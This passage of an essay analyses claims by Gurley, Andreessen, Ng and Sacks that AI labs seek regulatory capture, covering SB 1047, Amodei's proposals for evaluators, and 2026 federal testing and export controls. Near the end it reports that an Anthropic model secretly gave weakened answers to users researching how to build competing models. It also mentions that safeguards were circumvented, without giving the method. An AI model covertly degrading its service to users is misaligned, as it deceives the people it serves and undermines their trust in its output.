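Steve Blank, an entrepreneur who writes about start-ups, agreed with Gurley about capture but thought he was giving founders bad advice. Blank (2023), in *Even the Smartest VCs Sometimes Get it Wrong*, argued that a start-up entering a regulated market needs a lobbying strategy from its first day, and should choose investors who know how to "play the game". He pointed to companies that had taken on protected incumbents and won: Airbnb fought zoning laws, Tesla fought laws that favoured car dealers, and Uber, where Gurley had been a board member, fought taxi licensing.

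Blank mostly agreed with Gurley about AI. He recalled that AT&T persuaded the government in 1921 that telephone service was a natural monopoly, then dominated it for decades. He suspected that the AI companies had similarly gone to Congress to "lock-in their lead".

Blank's examples show that capture doesn't always keep newcomers out. But Uber had investors who could pay for a long fight, and a service that millions of people wanted to keep. A few volunteers who release a model for free have no revenue to spend on lobbyists. Blank's advice would help a well-funded AI start-up much more than it would help the open-source developers Gurley was worried about.

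### Publishing political money

Gurley's main remedy was "massive transparency". He wanted the law to require immediate disclosure of the money in politics that OpenSecrets, a non-profit, already tracks voluntarily: "Like the minute a check lands, everyone knows." According to TubeGraph, he also wanted to limit the movement of officials between government and industry, and to overturn *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that freed companies to spend money on elections. He doubted that legislators would vote for reforms that hurt their own interests.

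It isn't clear that faster disclosure would have changed any of Gurley's cases. A Philadelphia newspaper had already described Comcast's chief lobbyist as the city's "most powerful unelected official". Faulkner's donations and Stenzel's career were public knowledge. Disclosure also does nothing about a regulator that is merely slow, or about influence that doesn't involve a donation, such as Altman's public offer to suggest people who could run an AI agency.

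### Gurley's conditions for a safety regulator

By 2026 Gurley's main target was Anthropic. Benzinga's *Bill Gurley Says Anthropic Isn't Building Software—It's 'Midwifing A Deity'* reported that in May he called it "one of the most aggressive lobbying startups of all time". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in the most capable models in a long post on X, so that safety work could catch up. He proposed giving third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test a company's models and check its safety practices, access similar to that of employees. The evaluators would also report incidents and examine how companies train their models. Altman and Elon Musk supported him.

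Gurley replied on 16 September. Eastmoney's *知名投资人警告：Anthropic CEO的AI监管设想存在缺陷* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes his post at length. He wrote that he disliked regulation because it is hard to design well and industries capture it very easily, but that if people insisted on it, they should at least try to design it properly. He argued that if safety is the first goal, the regulator has to stand above the companies, with real power and responsibility for the results. He considered it structurally flawed to rely on a friendly third party with many ties to those companies.

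His evidence was the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. He wrote that investigators had found regulatory capture to be the central failure in both. "Go and ask Kiyoshi Kurokawa," he added (in translation), referring to the man who had chaired the Japanese parliament's Fukushima inquiry.

Gurley's Fukushima example is well supported. Kurokawa's commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and Tepco, the company that ran the plant, and described the relationship as regulatory capture. The findings on the 737 MAX are more mixed. Indonesian investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the first crash, including the design of the flight-control software, poor maintenance and the crew's response. A US House committee blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions, its secrecy, and grossly insufficient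 oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Both regulators were government agencies that already had legal power over the companies. Japan's nuclear regulator, which the government abolished in 2012, was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear energy. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. *Boeing 737 Max* (Stubblefield, 2026), a University of Michigan case study, explains that agencies tend to hand over such work when an industry's technology gets ahead of their expertise and budgets. An AI regulator would face the same pressure, since most people who understand the strongest models work for the companies that build them.

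Congress strengthened the FAA's control over the Boeing employees who did the certifying, but this did not quickly fix the problem. The Senate Commerce Committee later complained in a statement that interference with the employees' work was still occurring. Gurley's cases support his warning about close ties, but they also show that a regulator can have legal authority over an industry and still fail to control it.

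Amodei's position was stronger than Gurley's reply suggests. In June he had called for binding rules that would give independent auditors what SiliconANGLE (2026) described as "effective veto power". Unlike the certifiers at Boeing, his evaluators would work for outside organisations, and the company they evaluated could not fire them.

Giving evaluators employee-like access would make it harder for a company to hide a bad result, which partly answers Gurley's objection. But evaluators who are there only by invitation have no legal authority to stop the company from training or releasing a model. To come close to what Gurley wanted, they would also need the veto that Amodei had called for in June.

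## Where the three agree, where Gurley differs, and what has happened since

| | Andreessen | Ng | Gurley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wants the rules | Chief executives, with sincere believers as allies | Some large technology companies and their lobbyists | Incumbents in any industry; in AI, Altman and others |
| What drives them | Profits in a protected market | Avoiding competition from open source | Protecting their lead, above all from open source |
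| What part fear plays | Wins over legislators; mostly unfounded | Makes licensing look sensible; overblown | A small one: incumbents give open source a bad name |
| Who is shut out | Start-ups and open source | Open-source developers above all | Start-ups and open source |
| What to do instead | Let companies compete; enforce existing law | Regulate applications; require transparency | Publish political money; make any regulator independent |

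### What the leading labs have asked for

All three expected the leading labs to gain from licensing and counted open source among the competitors the labs feared. On a podcast soon after his essay, Andreessen said a rule would keep newcomers out because an AI company would need "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people", former officials on its payroll and staff to work through compliance checklists (Fortune, 2023). Mark Zuckerberg had admitted much the same in 2018, when Congress was considering rules for social media. Reason quoted him as saying that Facebook had the resources to follow more rules, but that this "might be harder for a smaller company getting started".

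A company can benefit from a rule it didn't ask for, so whether the labs lobbied for such rules is a separate question from whether they would gain from them. Ramaswamy, the chief legal officer of Andreessen's firm, wrote in 2024 that the big companies had used the Senate's AI forums to push for licensing that would largely exclude competitors. The roadmap senators produced after those forums did not recommend a licensing system.

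That year the labs had a chance to support a strict law in California, SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and follow them, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should set the rules. Anthropic asked for changes, including the removal of the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of those changes, Amodei told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The governor vetoed it. Andreessen's firm and Ng had also fought the bill, which put them on the same side as OpenAI.

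This is evidence against the view that the labs want strict rules, but it isn't decisive. SB 1047 didn't require a licence, and its cost threshold exempted most start-ups. The labs would have paid to comply without getting any protection from newcomers, and Stigler's theory predicts that an industry will oppose a rule like that.

Altman's reversal is better evidence because it concerned licensing itself. In May 2025 he told senators that making companies get government approval before releasing powerful models would be "disastrous", though two years earlier he had proposed an agency with that power. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just shown how quickly a cheaper rival could catch up, so a lab counting on licences to protect its lead had more reason to want them than before.

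OpenAI did seek another kind of protection in March 2025, when it suggested to the White House that the United States and its allies ban Chinese-made models that posed security risks. *Innovation not litigation* (Malik, 2025) reproduces Gurley's comment that American AI companies should spend their time innovating instead of "begging for protection from competition". He was also criticising Anthropic's lobbying. A ban on foreign models would benefit the labs roughly as the oil import quota benefited the refiners Stigler described.

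Anthropic has moved towards stricter rules, while OpenAI has moved away from them. Anthropic backed SB 53, a narrower California law of 2025 that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In June 2026, after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two strongest models, the company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear" (EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

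Four months later, Anthropic was circulating a much milder bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged it "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because of how much state law it would have replaced. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state law, and according to Mowshowitz, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the bill better.

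Anthropic drafted a law that would govern it, which would not have surprised Stigler. But the draft doesn't match what Andreessen, Gurley and Ng predicted. It contained no licensing requirement that would keep newcomers out, and overriding state laws would have helped Anthropic's competitors too.

### Sacks's charge and Amodei's answer

David Sacks, a venture investor, co-hosts the podcast behind the summit where Gurley spoke. In October 2025, while he was the White House's AI adviser, he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. He repeated the charge in a June 2026 post, which *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* (Newcomer and Dotan, 2026) reproduces.

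By August he was warning of a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. He wrote that models would have to wait for testing and approval while China's would not (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

Amodei replied that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He said Anthropic tried hard to make proposals that would slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or applied only to the most advanced models.

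Anthropic's June 2026 proposal is a good test of this. According to Newcomer and Dotan, it covered only models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, by developers that earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. OpenAI probably passed the computing threshold with GPT-4 in 2023, so by 2026 that threshold alone would have exempted few serious competitors. Most exemptions would come from the revenue and spending test. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and a $300 million research budget would be exempt however powerful its model was.

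The exemption addresses most of Sacks's charge for start-ups. A growing company would eventually lose the exemption, but by then it could afford to comply, since even a fixed cost of $5 million a year is only 1 percent of $500 million. The exemption does reduce safety, though, because a small company could release a dangerous model without following the rules.

Open source is harder to protect with a size threshold because Meta and Alibaba, which have both released open models, are far too large for an exemption. Neither could withdraw those models if a rule required it. Amodei wrote that he wanted to "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks, but how much room depends on rules that nobody has written yet. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, lists open-source restrictions as the first pillar of Amodei's safety plan and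 compares him to a drug company designing the approval process for its generic rivals.

Newcomer and Dotan thought Amodei was sincere, and pointed to Anthropic's long record of worrying about safety. They also found it funny that supporting regulation had turned out to be good business for Anthropic, because it helped the company recruit AI researchers. Sacks could accept both points and still object to the rules.

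Kahn replied to Sacks that plenty of industries thrive under safety rules. He repeated a quip by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. The city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. Kahn accepted that big chains probably find compliance easier, but thought the public was better off with food-safety rules.

Restaurants show that safety rules and competition can coexist. They are weaker evidence that competition can coexist with licensing, because inspectors do not approve every new dish before it goes on sale, whereas the FDA did approve Covid tests in advance.

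### Does the argument depend on the risk?

Andreessen and Ng rest much of their case on the claim that extinction risk is false or overblown. Gurley's case rests on how regulation turned out in other industries, so he could be right about licensing even if AI is as dangerous as Hinton thinks. There is nothing about extinction in TubeGraph's or Summify's summary of his 2023 talk, or in Mollman's report. The closest he came was to say that the incumbents' negative message about open source was not "accurate or fair".

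This makes his argument harder to refute but also means it proves less. Suppose a licensing agency would protect the three largest labs from competition and also cut the chance of a catastrophe from 5 percent to 4 percent. Gurley's cases are a reason to expect the loss of competition, but they don't show that this loss would outweigh the extra safety. Andreessen can reject the agency because he thinks there is almost no danger to reduce. Gurley would have to say how large he thinks the danger is, or show that a captured agency wouldn't reduce it. His September 2026 post on Boeing and Fukushima was a step towards the second.

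Gurley argued on a podcast in 2026 that earlier advances such as the industrial revolution had brought great prosperity despite early warnings, according to Summify. That is close to Andreessen's view. But Gurley also had a new theory about Anthropic, which he called the "Dr. Frankenstein theory", and it scared him more than regulatory capture. He said he had met people who were "excited about building a species that's superior to humans", according to Business Insider's *VC Bill Gurley Says Anthropic Is Trying to Build an AI God* (2026).

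Anthropic has never said it plans to build a deity, and part of Gurley's evidence was a speculative passage about future economies in an essay by Amodei. The theory is also hard to reconcile with the accusation of regulatory capture. In NDTV's *Anthropic thinks it's creating a god, say veteran investors*, Gurley says he at first thought the company's warnings were a mix of image-making and regulatory capture. If its staff really believe they are creating something superior to humanity, at least some of those warnings are probably sincere, and Gurley would have given the public a reason to want the company regulated.

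Some people who take extinction risk seriously also fear that the labs will capture the rules. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, published a list of nine complaints about Anthropic. They included the leaked bill and a new version of the company's safety policy, which dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei replied that Anthropic had to stay among the leaders to raise standards across the industry, and listed sacrifices it had made for safety, including arguing for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed. Mowshowitz, who thinks the technical problems of AI safety are unsolved, welcomed the reply but called Anthropic "a frustrating company". Noah (2026) supported regulation in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* but warned against leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

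Calvin and Sacks both distrust Anthropic's lobbying. Sacks thinks the company wants rules too strict for competitors to follow, while Calvin worries about rules too weak to stop Anthropic itself. Labs that need billions from investors have an obvious reason to want weak rules. Andreessen had predicted that the bootleggers would win because the Baptists were naive, but the Baptists were among the leaked bill's harshest critics.

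### Who has been shut out

Congress has not passed a law requiring a licence to build or release an AI model. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to let a Commerce Department centre test models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary testing programme. Under one of its clauses, the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, including for publishing or distributing them, so the clause also covers open source.

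Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed its export-licence requirement on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, officials had learned of a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic had not met their demand to withdraw the model. The department used a 2018 export-control law, HEAL Security reported, so it did not need a new law from Congress. It dropped the requirement about three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

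Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who writes Hyperdimensional, concluded that in practice the leading companies now needed "an explicit green light from the government". This resembles a licence, but not much like the one Andreessen, Gurley and Ng had feared, because it was first used against the company that Sacks had accused of seeking capture and gave the other labs no lasting protection from newcomers.

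The informality of the system should still worry Gurley, because large companies with offices in Washington can cope with unwritten rules much better than start-ups can. Ball pointed out that the FDA must explain in writing why it refuses a drug and must allow appeals. AI companies had no such protection and had to find out what officials wanted by talking to them. In August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to clear up the confusion. Smaller labs were unhappy that the government was keeping its rules private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

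The main dispute over open source has been about Chinese models. In July 2026 the White House was considering a ban on them after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to the machine-written summary in StationLM's *The Fight Over Open Source AI, Anthropic's $1.5B Payout, NYC Socialists* (2026), the hosts of Sacks's podcast argued that a ban would hurt American developers and amount to regulatory capture by Anthropic and OpenAI. They also thought it hypocritical of Anthropic to complain that Chinese companies were stealing its work through distillation (training one model on another's answers), even though Anthropic had itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over pirated training data.

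A ban would come closer than anything so far to what the three men predicted, because the best open models are Chinese and compete with the leading labs on price. But it would not prove the labs were behind it. Amodei denied wanting a ban on open-weight models, and a government worried about China would have its own reasons for one. Ng met American officials with such worries in 2023.

Labs can also hinder competitors without help from the government. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it secretly weakened the model's answers to users researching how to build other language models. After protests, it agreed to tell them. Ng (2026), in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, asked readers to imagine Microsoft barring customers from using its tools to write competing software. Anthropic's conduct is a strong argument for open models, since nobody can secretly weaken a model that runs on the user's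 own computers. But it is not an argument against regulation, because a government could ban companies from secretly weakening their products.

### What the critics stand to gain

Mollman noted in 2023 that venture capitalists might benefit if the start-ups they back could challenge the leading AI companies. That December, Andreessen's firm led a large investment in Mistral, a French company that has released many open models. Andreessen also sits on the board of Meta, which gave away its Llama models. But his firm owns shares in OpenAI as well, so he has interests on both sides.

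Ng runs AI Fund, which starts and invests in AI companies. Many such companies build applications on other developers' models, so they gain when models are cheap and plentiful. But he prefers regulating applications, which would put the burden on businesses like the ones he funds. He joined the board of Amazon in 2024, and Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so his attacks on Anthropic don't simply serve his financial interests either.

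Gurley remains at Benchmark, though he reduced his role there in 2020. According to Business Insider, he publicly defended the firm's $75 million investment in Manus, an AI start-up founded in China and acquired by Meta for $2 billion in December 2025. Manus built its product on other companies' models, so it too benefited from having many to choose from.

These interests are a reason to check the three men's factual claims as carefully as the labs'.

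In August 2025, Andreessen's firm also helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections), to oppose what its backers saw as excessive AI regulation. The group began with more than $100 million in commitments, and the firm had given it about $25 million by the end of the year. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, was another main donor. In February 2026, Anthropic, another AI lab, gave $20 million to a rival group.

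Gurley wanted donations disclosed as soon as they arrive. Super PACs have to name their donors, but can do so later. They can raise such sums because of *Citizens United* and a later court ruling that built on it. If the Supreme Court overturned *Citizens United*, as Gurley wants, Andreessen's firm and the labs could both lose their super PACs.
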